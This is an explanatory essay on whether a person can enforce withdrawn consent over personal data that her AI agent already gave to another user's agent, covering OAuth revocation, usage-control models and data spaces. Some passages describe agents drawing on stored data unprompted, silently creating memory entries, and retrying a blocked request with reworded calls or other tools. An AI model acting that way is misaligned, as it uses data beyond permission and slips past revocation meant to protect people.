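# Enforcing revoked permissions on data another user's agent already received

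## What is being revoked, and where the data has gone

Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission that somebody validly gave. People have long withdrawn permissions on personal data, for example by leaving a medical study, disconnecting an app from their email account, or asking a former employer to delete a file. The problem takes a new form with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a person with little supervision. Two people's agents can exchange personal details within seconds during a task, without either person reading the messages. If one person later withdraws permission, her details are already on a system that belongs to somebody else. The question is what, if anything, can enforce her withdrawal on that system.

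Suppose Ana wants a flat share and Ben has a ground-floor room to fill. Each has an agent that negotiates for them. Ana's agent discloses four things to Ben's: her diagnosis, which is why she needs the ground floor; the highest rent she would pay, £900 a month; the code to her current front door, so that Ben can visit to see the furniture she would bring; and a photograph of her. The talks fail, and Ana withdraws her permission for all of it. Ana is the sender and Ben is the receiver. The receiving agent is Ben's agent together with its memory, tools and the company that runs it (the provider).

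The four items differ in how long a copy stays useful. Ana can change the door code so that the old one stops working, but she can't change her diagnosis. Her rent ceiling will be out of date in a year or two, but until then it weakens her negotiating position with any landlord who learns it. A copy of the photograph is as good as the original.

Failed negotiations are common. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, describes an agent that gives a restaurant its user's address, fails to get a table and tries elsewhere, leaving the first restaurant with the address.

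### Agents, memory and permission

New America's *AI Agents and Memory* describes the parts of an agent. A large language model interprets and writes text, and an orchestrator plans the steps and picks the tools, such as a calendar, an email account, or a database. Credentials let the agent log in to those tools, and a memory carries information from one session to the next. This means that although encryption can protect Ana's diagnosis on its way to Ben's agent, the agent needs the diagnosis in plain text to use it.

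"Memory" can mean an agent's context window or its persistent state. The context window is the text the model can read during a single call, and it is gone when the call ends. Persistent state is what the agent keeps and can act on later. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, includes in it saved facts about people, task lists, stored permissions, credentials and records of what the agent did. An agent with only a context window would forget Ana by itself, but the agents people find useful over weeks and months have persistent state.

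A permission settles who may do what with which data, for what purpose and for how long. Most of the work on permissions for agents concerns a user and that user's own agent. For example, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) covers 21 papers and open-source systems, as well as five commercial agents, and examines how users set such limits and how software enforces them. Ana, however, gives her permission to Ben, for software that he chose and that is run by a company with which she may have no account. She has no settings page where she could change her mind. Quite possibly nobody wrote the permission down either, since she just told her agent to find a room and explain what needed explaining.

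Expiry also ends a permission, but on a date that both sides know beforehand. Google, for instance, lets users in some cases give an outside app access to their data for 30 or 180 days. Nobody has to notify the app when that period ends, because the limit was set at the start. When a user revokes a permission, however, everyone who holds the data has to be told. Jenkins and colleagues warn that the message may not reach an agent further down the line, which can then go on acting as though consent were still in force.

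Revocation also differs from never having had permission. If Ben's agent had tricked hers into revealing the diagnosis, everything Ben did with it would have been wrong from the start. But for a time he was entitled to it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, makes this distinction in Article 7(3), which privacy-regulation.eu's *Dossier for "Revocation" (Demo)* reproduces. The article lets people withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. Whether or not the GDPR binds a private person like Ben, his agent was free to store, summarise and forward what it had received while the permission stood, and it will have done so routinely.

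### Where the copies lie

By the time Ana withdraws, her four items may be in any of these places:

- The context window, if Ben's conversation with his agent is still open. Closing it clears the window, but usually leaves a saved transcript behind.
- Tool-call records. If the agent looked up step-free routes to the flat, or put Ana's visit in Ben's calendar, the request itself contained something about her, and both the agent and the tool may have kept it.
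- The provider's logs, which companies keep for debugging and to detect abuse. Ben cannot open these.
- Long-term memory, where there may now be an entry to the effect that Ana needs the ground floor and will go to £900.
- Derived copies, meaning whatever the receiving agent wrote from the data: a summary of the week's applicants, an extracted fact, a profile entry, or an embedding (a list of numbers that stands for the meaning of a text, so that software can search by meaning).
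- Backups of all the above, on whatever schedule the provider follows.
- Model weights, if the provider trains on its users' conversations. Weights are the numbers that make up the model itself, and Ding and colleagues point out that nobody can drop a fact from them as one drops a row from a database.
- Messages to the landlord. The agent may have forwarded the photograph and the reason for the ground floor, and the landlord has a mailbox, perhaps an agent as well.
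- Ben's own head.

Ben did not choose most of these, and he might not be able to name them. Derived copies are especially hard to find because they may not contain the words Ana's agent sent. Jenkins and colleagues observe that sensitive information about a person can be inferred even when nobody has disclosed it. A search for the word "diagnosis" will not find a note that an applicant cannot manage stairs and has hospital appointments on Tuesdays, but Ben's next agent can learn nearly as much from that note as from the diagnosis itself.

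### Four degrees of revocation

"I withdraw my permission" can mean at least four things, and they ask for very different amounts of work from different people.

| Degree | What Ana needs to happen | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| No further access | Ben's agent can fetch nothing more. Her agent stops answering, she closes any folder she had opened to his, and she changes the door code. | Ana, with her own providers |
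| No further use | Copies may stay where they are, but nobody reads them or acts on them. Ben's agent leaves her diagnosis and her rent ceiling out of every later task. | Ben, his provider, the landlord |
| Erasure of copies | Every stored record of the four items goes, including derived copies and backups. | Ben, his provider, the landlord, each in their own systems |
| Removal of influence | Later outputs and decisions come out as they would have done had the agent never received the data. | Whoever trained a model on the data or decided something by it |

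An entry in the table can be satisfied without satisfying those below it. Ben's agent could erase the photograph today and download it again tomorrow from a folder that Ana forgot to close, so erasing copies doesn't necessarily end access. A lawyer might hold the whole correspondence under seal, which would prevent further use without erasing anything.

A requirement of no further use is hard to enforce because agents retrieve stored facts without being asked to. New America describes a hypothetical assistant that helps its user find a physical therapist. Much later, when the same user applies for disability accommodations, the assistant draws on that earlier request, unprompted, to recommend insurance. Ben's agent will leave Ana's diagnosis alone only if the entry is marked as off limits and the mark is checked at each retrieval.

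Erasing data can leave its influence in place. Suppose Ben's agent advertised the room at £800, learned that Ana would pay up to £900, and raised the price for the next applicant. If Ben then deletes every trace of Ana, the room still costs £900. To remove the influence, somebody would have to notice that the increase came from Ana's information and reverse it. Software rarely keeps the links needed to do this. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, only 27 offer any way to roll back what a stored record led to, and those include the easy cases in which only an internal record has to change.

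Medical research has offered graded withdrawal for years, which is some evidence that the distinctions are workable. UK Biobank, which holds health data and samples from volunteers, lets them withdraw in three ways. Under "no further contact", it stops writing to them but continues to collect data from their health records. Under "no further access", it collects nothing new, but researchers may still use what they have. Under "no further use", it destroys the information and samples, so this label covers both no further use and erasure of copies as the table defines them. UK Biobank does not promise removal of influence under any of the three. Our Future Health, a similar programme, is explicit about that limit. Its *How can I leave the programme?* offers a full withdrawal that destroys data and samples, apart from what the programme must keep for purposes such as auditing, and warns that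 the programme cannot remove them from research already done. Each programme is a single institution with staff, a register of who holds what, and every reason to keep volunteers' trust, all of which Ben lacks.

People seem to care which type of revocation they get. In *Reaching for Informed Revocation*, Agrafiotis, Creese and colleagues (2010) applied a model of revocation to data-handling cases from the EnCoRe research project, and found that people tended to change their default privacy preferences once they learned of all the types available to them. Ana's agent should therefore ask her which type she means before it sends anything to Ben's agent.

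### What revoking a token achieves

In most software, a "revoke" button only stops further access. It usually works through OAuth, the protocol behind the screens where users allow an app to connect to an account. Suppose that Ana's agent had let Ben's agent read the photograph and the medical letter in her cloud storage instead of sending them. The storage company's authorization server would issue an access token to Ben's agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the internet standard on the subject, defines a token as a string that represents the grant of authority from the owner of the data to the program. Ben's agent would send this string with each request, and the storage server would check it before returning the file. Often the agent also receives a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire.

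When access is revoked, the authorization server marks the token as invalid and may also cancel related tokens and the underlying grant. The next request for the photograph then fails. But the photograph that Ben's agent downloaded on Monday is an ordinary file on another company's computer, and opening it requires no token or call to Ana's storage. Google tells its users that after they revoke an app's access, the app can no longer reach their data, but they may have to ask its makers to delete the data they already have.

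The standard's designers gave little attention to Ana's problem. The request that Lodderstedt and colleagues specify comes from the program that holds the token, for example when a user logs out or uninstalls it, so Ben's agent would be asking for its own token to be revoked. The standard also allows Ana to cancel the grant from her side, but leaves the means to the storage company. The clean-up it mentions covers session data and old grants at the authorization server, not files at the receiver's end.

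Even a revocation that only blocks further access can take effect late. Some servers may receive notice of the invalidation before others, and some tokens are self-contained, so the storage server accepts them without checking with the authorization server that they are still valid. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest short-lived access tokens as one remedy, which relies on expiry. If a token lasts ten minutes, it can be used for at most ten minutes after a revocation that fails to get through. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, add that revoking a token doesn't settle what happens to credentials derived from it, cached authorizations, or work that another service has already accepted. If Ben's agent had queued an email to the landlord with the photograph attached, the email may still go out, and Ana's agent could request its cancellation but not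 force it.

*Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that act inside a user's accounts, describes a fuller form of revocation, which should invalidate credentials, stop pending actions and trigger duties to delete data or limit its retention, where such duties apply. OAuth provides the first of these. The actual flat-share talks involved no token, because Ana's agent put the data in its messages. The door code is the closest equivalent to a token. After the lock is changed, Ben's agent still has the digits, but they no longer work, just as a revoked token no longer works. Ana has no similar way to make the other three items unusable.

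### Willing, unable and unwilling receivers

For any revocation that goes beyond stopping further access, Ana depends on Ben and the systems he uses. If Ben wants to comply, his agent can find every entry about her, his provider carries deletions through to its logs and backups, and the landlord answers emails, then Ana's difficulty is mainly communication. Her message needs to name the items and the degree of revocation she wants. "Please forget me" wouldn't tell Ben whether he may keep the correspondence in case of a dispute.

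The most common case at present is probably a receiver who is willing to delete the data but unable to. Ben deletes the entry about Ana from his agent's memory page and believes he has finished. According to Ding and colleagues, ChatGPT's public documentation describes deletion from saved memories, chat history, files and connected apps as separate operations, so deleting an entry in one place leaves any copies in the others. They also cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, 96% of which the system had silently created. Ben can hardly delete entries he does not know exist. His provider may also refuse to purge its backups, in which case Ana's data would remain there even if Ben wants it deleted.

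The unwilling receiver wants to keep the data or go on using it. He can save the photograph elsewhere before he answers her, or note the £900 on paper for a friend who is letting a room. He may have a good reason. A landlord who turned Ana down might keep her diagnosis and the whole exchange because he fears a complaint of disability discrimination and wants to be able to show what he knew and when. Many people would think it reasonable for him to refuse Ana's request to erase it.

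## The argument that revocation cannot bind an unwilling receiver

If Ben refuses to cooperate, Ana might hope that software could enforce her withdrawal without him. Computer scientists were already looking for such a mechanism in 1975. That year, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* described it as "putting strings on information", meaning that the owner keeps some control after somebody else has legitimately received it. Their example was a taxpayer who shows her income to a tax adviser and wants to stop him from passing it to a firm that makes mailing lists. The few systems that attempted this at the time had incomplete mechanisms.

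Later writers concluded that no purely technical mechanism can do this against a receiver who resists. Put together, their reasons make an argument with four premises:

1. To act on data, the receiving agent must have it in readable form.
2. Whatever is readable on a machine the receiver controls, the receiver can copy.
3. Nobody outside can establish that no copy remains.
4. Even with every copy gone, conclusions drawn from the data persist.

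Therefore any revocation that goes beyond stopping further access depends on the receiver's cooperation.

Druschel, Backes and Tirtea (2011) came close to stating the whole argument in *The right to be forgotten*, a paper for the EU's network security agency. In their example, while Alice is allowed to view Bob's personal information on a screen, she can photograph it, take notes or memorise it. When Bob later asks for erasure, the system deletes every copy it knows about but misses hers. In *Share No More Than the Request Requires*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol for disclosing personal data from one user's AI agent to another's, and they concede that revocation cannot guarantee the removal of copies or of inferences drawn from them.

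### Objections to each premise

**Readable form.** Ben's agent can't look for a step-free route unless its model can process the words "step-free", but Ben doesn't need to see them. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) considers agents that run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a computer that is meant to hide its contents from the computer's operator. The data would be readable only inside the TEE, and the agent could commit to forgetting it if the talks failed. Whether this defeats the premise depends on whether such an agent can do useful work for Ben without revealing Ana's data in its answers, and on how much it would cost someone with physical access to the hardware to break in.

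Schneier (2000) argued in *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software* that skilled users control their own computers, so they can find the code that enforces a protected program's limits and disable it. But Ben's agent probably runs on his provider's servers, which he doesn't control. If the two agents exchange the diagnosis and the provider never displays it to Ben, he has nothing on screen to photograph, and the example of Alice and her camera no longer applies. The provider could still copy everything, so Ana would be relying on the provider instead of Ben. The relevant evidence is how well locks on receivers' devices have held up, and the longest record comes from digital rights management (DRM), the technology that makes a device enforce a seller's limits on copying.

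Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement. It is hard to prove that a system meets it, because one has to show that one has anticipated every possible threat. "No copy remains" is also a negative claim, and to verify it the sender would have to search places she has never heard of. One can reply that she needs only good evidence, not proof. Pretschner, Hilty and Basin (2006) suggest in *Distributed Usage Control* that a sender who cannot see whether data is gone may still be able to see that the receiver's system ran the command to delete it, and that a watermark can identify whose copy leaked. A good test would be to have people hide copies on purpose, then measure how many an auditor finds and how often the auditor accuses someone who kept nothing.

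**Conclusions.** This premise concerns what remains after the derived copies are also deleted, such as the higher price on Ben's room. An agent can also draw the same conclusions again from records that nobody thought to delete. Khanzadeh and colleagues mention an agent working out a psychiatric diagnosis from the name of a medication. The main objection is that many conclusions are reversible. Ben can lower the price again, and an agent that had logged which of its outputs relied on Ana's data could redo them without it. One could test how much of the data's effect remains by comparing the behavior of an agent that received the data and then deleted it with that of an identical agent that never had it.

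### Which premises each degree needs

Stopping further access needs none of the premises to be false. Ana does it with her own providers, and it works whatever Ben does.

The premises about readable form and copying are enough to show that nobody can force Ben to stop using the data. If he can move a readable copy out of reach of the software that checks permissions, he can use that copy unchecked. It matters less that Ana can't search for the copy, because she may still notice when it is used. If another landlord who knows Ben opens by asking for exactly £900, she has grounds for suspicion.

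The copying premise and the checking premise are both problems for erasure. Ben can defeat deletion by copying the photograph, and nobody outside can check whether he has. Even if he deletes every copy, he may be unable to prove to Ana that he did.

The premise about conclusions is enough to block the removal of influence, even if the other three are false. It is also the only premise that causes as much trouble for a willing receiver as for an unwilling one. Ben may be sorry that his agent told the landlord why Ana wanted the ground floor, but he can't make the landlord think about her as he did before. So "depends on the receiver's cooperation" is too optimistic for this degree, since Ben can cooperate fully and still fail. (He may fail at the lower degrees as well, for more ordinary reasons: *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) covers five agent-memory systems, none of which enforced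 a revocation that arrived as ordinary text contradicting an earlier record.)

### "Can be copied" does not mean "will be copied"

The argument is weaker than it looks because its premises are about what a receiver could do, whereas Ana's risk depends on what Ben is likely to do. Schneier thought that no countermeasure works against a skilled attacker, but he conceded that almost any countermeasure works against an average user and that such limits keep "the honest honest". He was still pessimistic because a skilled attacker can turn her method into a tool that anyone can use with a click.

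His examples were films, music, software and games, which sellers distribute to very large numbers of people. A studio loses control of a film as soon as one buyer in a million copies it and puts it online. Ana's position is better because she has far fewer receivers. Suppose, for illustration, that each receiver independently has a 1% chance of keeping a forbidden copy. With *n* receivers, the chance that at least one keeps a copy is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 1% if Ana deals only with Ben, and over 99% for a seller with 500 customers. But agents make it easy to contact many people. If Ana's agent approaches forty landlords in an evening and tells each one her diagnosis, that chance is about a third.

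Disappearing messages in the messaging app Signal are useful even though all four premises are true of them. The messages are deleted from every participant's devices after a set time, which starts for each recipient once they have read the message. When the feature came out, moxie0 (2016), in *Disappearing messages for Signal*, called it "collaborative" and warned users not to rely on it where "your contact is your adversary". Signal still gives this warning on its help page, and adds that a recipient who wants a record can photograph the screen with another camera. Friends who use the feature agree that the messages should be deleted and just don't want to have to remember to do it themselves.

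### Facts that can change and facts that can't

All four premises are about copies of the data and what people conclude from them, not about the facts the data describes. Ana can sometimes change one of those facts, or wait until it is no longer true, which makes the copy useless even though nobody has deleted it. The table sorts her four items on this basis and adds a hypothetical fifth, her live location on the day of a viewing, shared so that Ben knew when to expect her.

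| Item | Can Ana change the fact? | Does it go out of date by itself? | What is an old copy worth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door code | Yes, in minutes | No | Nothing, once she has changed the code |
| Live location | Yes, by moving | Within minutes or hours | Very little by the next day |
| Rent ceiling | Only by changing what she is prepared to pay | Within a year or two | Little to Ben once the talks are over, more to her next landlord |
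| Diagnosis | No | Rarely | About as much as on the first day |
| Photograph | No | Very slowly | About as much as on the first day |

Software developers face the door-code problem when they accidentally put a password into a shared code repository. Every colleague may have a full copy of the repository, called a clone. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* tells developers to revoke or replace the password first, and notes that this may be all they need to do. Removing the password from the repository's history is much more work. The owner can't delete it from other people's clones, and a colleague who works from an old clone can put it back by accident. Similarly, a restored backup could bring Ana's old door code back into Ben's agent's memory months after he deleted it. By then the code would no longer open her door, but if she hadn't also changed it on her phone, it would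 still unlock that.

A single location reading tells Ben little an hour later, but a month of readings would show where Ana sleeps and which clinic she goes to. Other records can also form patterns. Jenkins and colleagues describe a pet-care assistant that schedules deliveries, and somebody could use that schedule to work out when the owner's home is empty. If Ben's agent had stored every reading, Ana couldn't rely on the data going stale to protect her.

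The rent ceiling was most useful to Ben while he was setting a price for Ana. Once the talks have failed, he has little use for it unless they negotiate again. Schlegel and Sun discuss bargaining in which remembered offers affect what the parties do later, and argue that agents able to forget those offers credibly could reach agreement more efficiently. Ana could make the old figure false by refusing to pay more than £800 from now on, but then she would lose flats she would gladly have taken at £900.

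She cannot change her diagnosis or her face. The Illinois General Assembly drew the same distinction in *740 ILCS 14/5* (2008), the findings behind the state's biometric privacy law. Legislators reasoned that a person can change a compromised social security number, but her biometrics are unique to her body, so once they are compromised she has "no recourse". They were thinking of things like finger scans in grocery stores, but the reasoning also fits a photograph, since software can recognise a face from one.

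These cases suggest considering whether the fact can be changed or will soon expire before considering whether the data can be recalled. Changing the fact comes first because it needs nobody's cooperation. It also works against copies Ana doesn't know about, including the landlord's and any that Ben has hidden. She still can't stop Ben from copying the old door code or check whether he did, but neither matters once the code has changed. A new code can't undo a visit that somebody has already made with the old one.

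For the diagnosis and the photograph, the answer to the first question is no, and the second leads back to Ben. What Ana's agent sends in the first place therefore matters more. In the protocol Khanzadeh and colleagues propose, the requesting agent first gets a text answer with references to the underlying records, and gets the records themselves only if their owner approves each one. Ana's agent could have told Ben's that she needs step-free access without mentioning the diagnosis. It could also have asked Ana for a door code that worked for one afternoon.

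### Does the argument prove too much?

People keep each other's secrets every day without technical enforcement. A friend or doctor who knows about Ana's diagnosis could repeat it to anyone, but confiding in them still has value. The argument therefore doesn't show that revocation is worthless against anyone who can copy the data.

The argument shows only that revocation beyond the first degree depends on the receiver's cooperation, and people cooperate for many reasons, such as affection, professional rules, and fear of being caught. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that contracts, ignorance or barbed wire can provide some of the protection that a computer doesn't. Their example of a restriction that already worked, more or less, was the "Top Secret" label on military papers. The holder can still read a labeled document aloud, but he knows from the label that he risks severe penalties if he does.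 Pretschner and colleagues compare this kind of enforcement to traffic cameras, which can't prevent drivers from running a red light but let the police fine those who are photographed.

Druschel and colleagues consider erasure technically feasible in what they call closed systems, such as a company's internal network, where everyone who handles the data can be trusted or held accountable, although an employee could still photograph a screen. The copying premise therefore holds inside the company too, but the employer knows who had access and can hold them accountable.

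Much of this may not carry over to Ana and Ben. Unlike a friend who has known Ana for years and expects to see her again, Ben is a stranger who may never deal with her after this week. A person usually has to decide to betray a secret, but an agent may mention the diagnosis simply because it matched a search. The social rules are also less settled. Much privacy research rests on contextual integrity, the idea that passing information on is acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting in which somebody shared it. Experts convened by Jenkins and colleagues disagreed about whether agents have settings with clear enough norms for this idea to work, and some wanted to discard it.

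So Ana can't assume that Ben's agent will treat her diagnosis as a friend would. According to Pretschner and colleagues, a sender who can neither control nor observe whether a receiver meets an obligation can only get the receiver's commitment before releasing the data, and perhaps remind him of it later. Ana's agent sent the diagnosis without asking for a commitment, so she has nothing to remind Ben of.

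## Usage control: checking permission for as long as data is used

Suppose Ana's agent had asked for a commitment before it sent anything, and Ben's provider had agreed to run software to enforce it. The software would need a rule that still applies after the data has arrived. Ordinary access control has no such rule because it checks a request only at the start. Usage control continues checking for as long as the data is in use.

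### Ana's permission as a rule

Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), gave usage control the form on which much later work builds. A subject, such as Ben's agent, wants to exercise a right, such as reading, on an object, such as Ana's diagnosis. Subjects and objects have attributes, for instance a role, a security label or a credit balance. Three kinds of test decide whether the use may go ahead, and they supply the letters in the model's name:

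- Authorizations compare the attributes of the subject and the object with a rule.
- Obligations (the B is their second letter) check that somebody has done what the rule demands, such as accepting a licence.
- Conditions concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or the location of the device.

A system can run a test before the use begins or keep running it while the use continues. Use can also change attributes. For example, Ana could give her door code a counter that starts at one. The first use would reduce the counter to zero, and a second request would fail. Park and Sandhu combine the three kinds of test with the timing of the check and of any attribute update. They discard the combinations that have no practical use, which leaves 16 basic models.

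Some attributes change only when an administrator changes them. Park and Sandhu call these "immutable", a slightly unfortunate word, since their values do change. Ana's consent is of this kind: reading her diagnosis does nothing to it, but she can withdraw it whenever she likes. In their notation her permission needs two rules:

```
allowed(agent, diagnosis, read)  ⇒  consent(diagnosis) = given
                                    and task(agent) = room talks

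stopped(agent, diagnosis, read)  ⇐  consent(diagnosis) ≠ given
                                    or task(agent) ≠ room talks
```

The arrows point in opposite directions because consent and the right task are necessary for access but may not be sufficient, while a change in either is enough to end a reading already under way. Ben's provider can therefore add further requirements for access. Ana could add an obligation (Ben's agent must notify hers before each reading) and a condition (no reading after the end of the month).

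Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues, in *Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control*, rewrote the model in temporal logic and gave every use a status that changes as it proceeds. With those statuses, a withdrawal in mid-use goes like this:

1. At 10:00 Ben's agent asks to read the diagnosis. The status changes from *initial* to *requesting*.
2. The monitor, which is the software that applies the rules, finds that consent is given and the task is right. It permits the access, and the status becomes *accessing*.
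3. At 10:04, while the agent is still comparing the diagnosis with the floor plans of two rooms, Ana withdraws. Her agent sets the consent attribute to "withdrawn".
4. The next check fails. The monitor ends the access, the status becomes *revoked*, and the agent loses the record partway through its comparison.
5. At 10:10 the agent asks again. This time the first rule fails, and the status goes from *requesting* to *denied*.

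Zhang and colleagues assume for simplicity that these actions happen instantly. A real monitor that checked once a minute would let the agent keep using the data for up to a minute after Ana's message arrived, and the message also takes time to arrive.

The larger difficulty is that agents read quickly. If Ben's agent had finished with the record at 10:03, the status would have been *end*, and in Zhang and colleagues' model the system makes no usage decisions after that point. Checking during use therefore adds little for software that reads a medical letter in under a second. How the monitor defines a use matters more. If the diagnosis is still in the agent's context window, every further call to the language model uses it again. A monitor that treated each call as a new request would detect the withdrawal at the next call, while one that counted only the original download would miss it.

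Derived copies need similar care. Park and Sandhu call anything created by exercising a right on another object a "derivative object", and hold that it needs the same protection as the original. Their example is the log that a music player writes. A memory entry saying that an applicant needs the ground floor also fits the definition, but somebody has to link the entry to Ana's consent when the agent writes it, and the model doesn't specify how.

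The model also leaves open who may change the consent attribute. Park and Sandhu call a person whom the data describes, such as Ana, an "identifiee", and they say that ideally she would share in the decision with whoever provides the data and whoever uses it. But their core model covers only the decision about the user, and they leave the relations between the parties for later work. Ana's withdrawal therefore depends on an arrangement outside the model that lets a stranger's message change a setting on Ben's system.

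### What a sender can control and what she can only observe

Pretschner, Hilty and Basin started from data that has already moved to another party's machine. They distinguish two kinds of requirement. Provisions concern the past and present, so the sender can check them before releasing anything, while obligations concern what the receiver does afterwards. (Park and Sandhu use "obligation" for actions before or during use, so "delete within 30 days" is an obligation for Pretschner and colleagues but falls outside the core of UCON.) One example from Pretschner and colleagues is a rule that the receiver may use data until its owner states otherwise, which is revocation in the sense of no further use.

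In their model no party can see inside another's system. The sender therefore has to sort her obligations by what the available mechanisms let her do about each. She can control an obligation if some mechanism ensures that the receiver acts only within its limits. She can observe it if she would find out about a breach. Where she can do neither, she tries to weaken the obligation into one she can observe, and takes whatever is left on trust. Applied to Ana's wishes, the sorting might look like this:

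| What Ana wants | Type of requirement | What her side can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's agent signs an agreement before it receives anything | Provision | Refuse to send |
| Nobody reads the diagnosis after she withdraws | Obligation she can control, if a trusted monitor guards every copy | Rely on the monitor to block the reading |
| Ben's agent deletes the photograph within 30 days | Obligation she can observe only in a weaker form | Check a trusted log for the delete command |
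| Her rent ceiling has no effect on what Ben asks of the next applicant | Obligation she can neither control nor observe | Ask for a promise |

The weakening in the third row is valid only if every breach of the weaker obligation is also a breach of the original. If the log shows no delete command after 30 days, Ben's agent has not deleted the photograph, so Ana won't accuse an innocent receiver. She may still miss a breach, because the agent could have run the command and kept a second copy in another folder.

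For obligations of this sort, the mechanism does not enforce the deletion itself, only a consequence if it detects a failure, such as a lower trust rating for the receiver or legal action. Pretschner and colleagues call this consequence a compensation. It works between companies that trade every week, but a lower rating from Ana would harm Ben only if future flatmates could see it.

The roles can also change from one exchange to the next. Pretschner and colleagues describe a phone that sends its location to a mobile network, which passes it on to a service provider. If the phone's owner wants the provider to delete the location after use, the network has to impose that requirement on the provider when it hands over the data. Ben's agent is in the network's position when it writes to the landlord. If it forwards the photograph without Ana's conditions, the landlord's software has no rule to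 apply, even if its monitor works well.

### The assumption about the receiver

Every version of usage control so far needs a monitor on the receiver's side that the receiver does not bypass. Park and Sandhu state that controlling data after it leaves the sender requires a trusted monitor on the user's machine, but they do not cover its design. Pretschner and colleagues expected the first systems to appear in organisations such as banks, supermarket chains and militaries, partly because computers there are easier to control and partly because some of the parties would break the rules only by accident.

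So usage control depends on the receiver accepting a monitor and leaving it running. It doesn't stop an unwilling receiver from copying whatever is readable on his machine, so it gives Ana almost no protection if Ben won't cooperate. If he will, it helps her a good deal, because he can't keep a promise about memory entries he never sees, but a monitor could apply it to those entries.

If the monitor ran on the provider's servers, Ben could not remove it. But the provider would have to accept instructions about data in Ben's account from Ana, who may not be its customer.

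### How industrial data spaces do it

Companies have gone furthest in building such monitors, in what they call data spaces. Each participant in a data space keeps its own data and exchanges it through software called a connector. *Usage Control in the International Data Space* (Eitel, Jung and colleagues, 2019) describes a car maker and a parts supplier that warn each other about fires, earthquakes and other threats to deliveries. To do this, the supplier has to reveal its own suppliers, and it worries that the car maker will use the names to buy from them directly. It therefore requires the car maker to use the data to manage risks, never for purchasing, and to delete it after 14 days. The supplier must delete the car maker's data after three days.

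Suppose a purchasing program at the car maker requests the list of names. An enforcement point in the connector intercepts the data flow and queries a decision point to check whether the policy allows it. If the decision requires facts missing from the request, such as a device's location, the decision point gets them from an information point. The decision point denies the request because the target is not the risk-management system. On day 14, an execution point runs the deletion. Ana's rule could work the same way, except that the decision would depend on the task of Ben's agent instead of the target system.

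The protection weakens with distance from the connector. Eitel and colleagues describe the layers as an onion, with the connector at the centre, followed by the database that stores the data, the application that uses it, and the employee's own computer. The database can stay as it is if the connector encrypts the data before storing it, but then every use has to go through the connector. The application and the employee's computer need changes to software that somebody else may have written. On the computer, the operating system has to be changed to block printing and screenshots. Eitel and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still photograph the screen with a phone, and that usage control builds on existing trust in the other party rather than creating it.

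Some mechanisms called usage control in data spaces are useful but provide only the first degree of revocation, no further access. Eclipse EDC's *Policy Monitor*, part of an open-source connector, runs on the provider's side and re-checks the policies of transfers in progress. *Access control for Data Spaces* (2025) gives a similar example: a subscriber whose rights have ended should stop receiving new notifications.

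*Developing an Operational Model for an Internet of Data Based Trusted Data* (2026) describes a stronger design for a vocational education data space. Its policy engine checks every request, and rejects and logs any that break the policy. For sensitive joint work, data users receive only the results, not the raw records. People's agents may come to use data spaces too. *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval and Natural Language Driven Data* (2026) describes a way for people without technical training to reach data-space connectors through an agent, with usage policies written in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), the de facto standard in European data spaces.

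The other obstacle is cost. *105 Policies*, in the International Data Spaces Association's rulebook, advises that guaranteed control is too expensive for low-value data that has no special legal protection, and that participants should instead monitor how such data is used and fall back on a contract. It recommends stronger measures for sensitive data. Ana's diagnosis is sensitive, but nobody in a flat share has a car maker's budget. She would get this kind of protection only if agent providers built it once for all their users.

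### Obligations with deadlines

Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues (2025) observe in *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* that, twenty years after Park and Sandhu's paper, usage control still had no standard specification or widely adopted implementation. Their framework, GUCON, handles duties that continue after use, which UCON left out. It stores facts and time-stamped events in a database and compares them with rules of the form "if this condition holds, this party must do this to that resource between a start time and a deadline". Their test case is a hospital where a doctor must sign a report within 12 hours of a patient's discharge.

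For Ana, the condition would be her withdrawal, and the required action would be deleting the photograph within 30 days. The obligation is active from the withdrawal until day 30. It is fulfilled if the database records a deletion in that period and violated if day 30 passes without one. Software can work out the obligation's state at any moment and report it to both sides.

Akaichi and colleagues allow an obligation to have no deadline. Such an obligation can never be violated, because there is no moment at which the receiver has failed. An ordinary request such as "Please delete my photograph" has no deadline, so Ben can agree to it sincerely, do nothing for three years and still not be in breach. Even with a deadline, it is unclear whether late deletion is a violation. The written definition covers an action that nobody has performed by the deadline, whereas the prototype's algorithm also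 counts an action performed late. Ana's agent should name a date and say how late deletion will be treated.

GUCON detects breaches after they happen and depends on its records. If Ben's agent writes the log, the log can show data as deleted when it wasn't.

Hariri's doctoral thesis on UCON+, a development of UCON, deals with a different limit of the model, its fixed sequence of statuses. Hariri builds a policy engine in which policies also govern the values of attributes and define the life cycle of the thing under control. One application uses this life cycle to run contract negotiations between a provider and a user of data, and another tracks data objects in a shared hub from beginning to end. With an engine like this, Ana's photograph could pass through stages such as "offered", "in use", "withdrawn" and "erased", each with its own rules, so control would continue after Ben's agent finishes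 reading.

### When agents have already handed on the work

Permission given to an AI agent often starts work that continues after the original request has ended. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has got. If Ben's agent has already submitted a request to another service, Ana needs that service's help to stop that request. Agents make this harder because, after a timeout, an agent may try again with different wording or a different tool. The service then can't recognise the second attempt as a repeat of the first.

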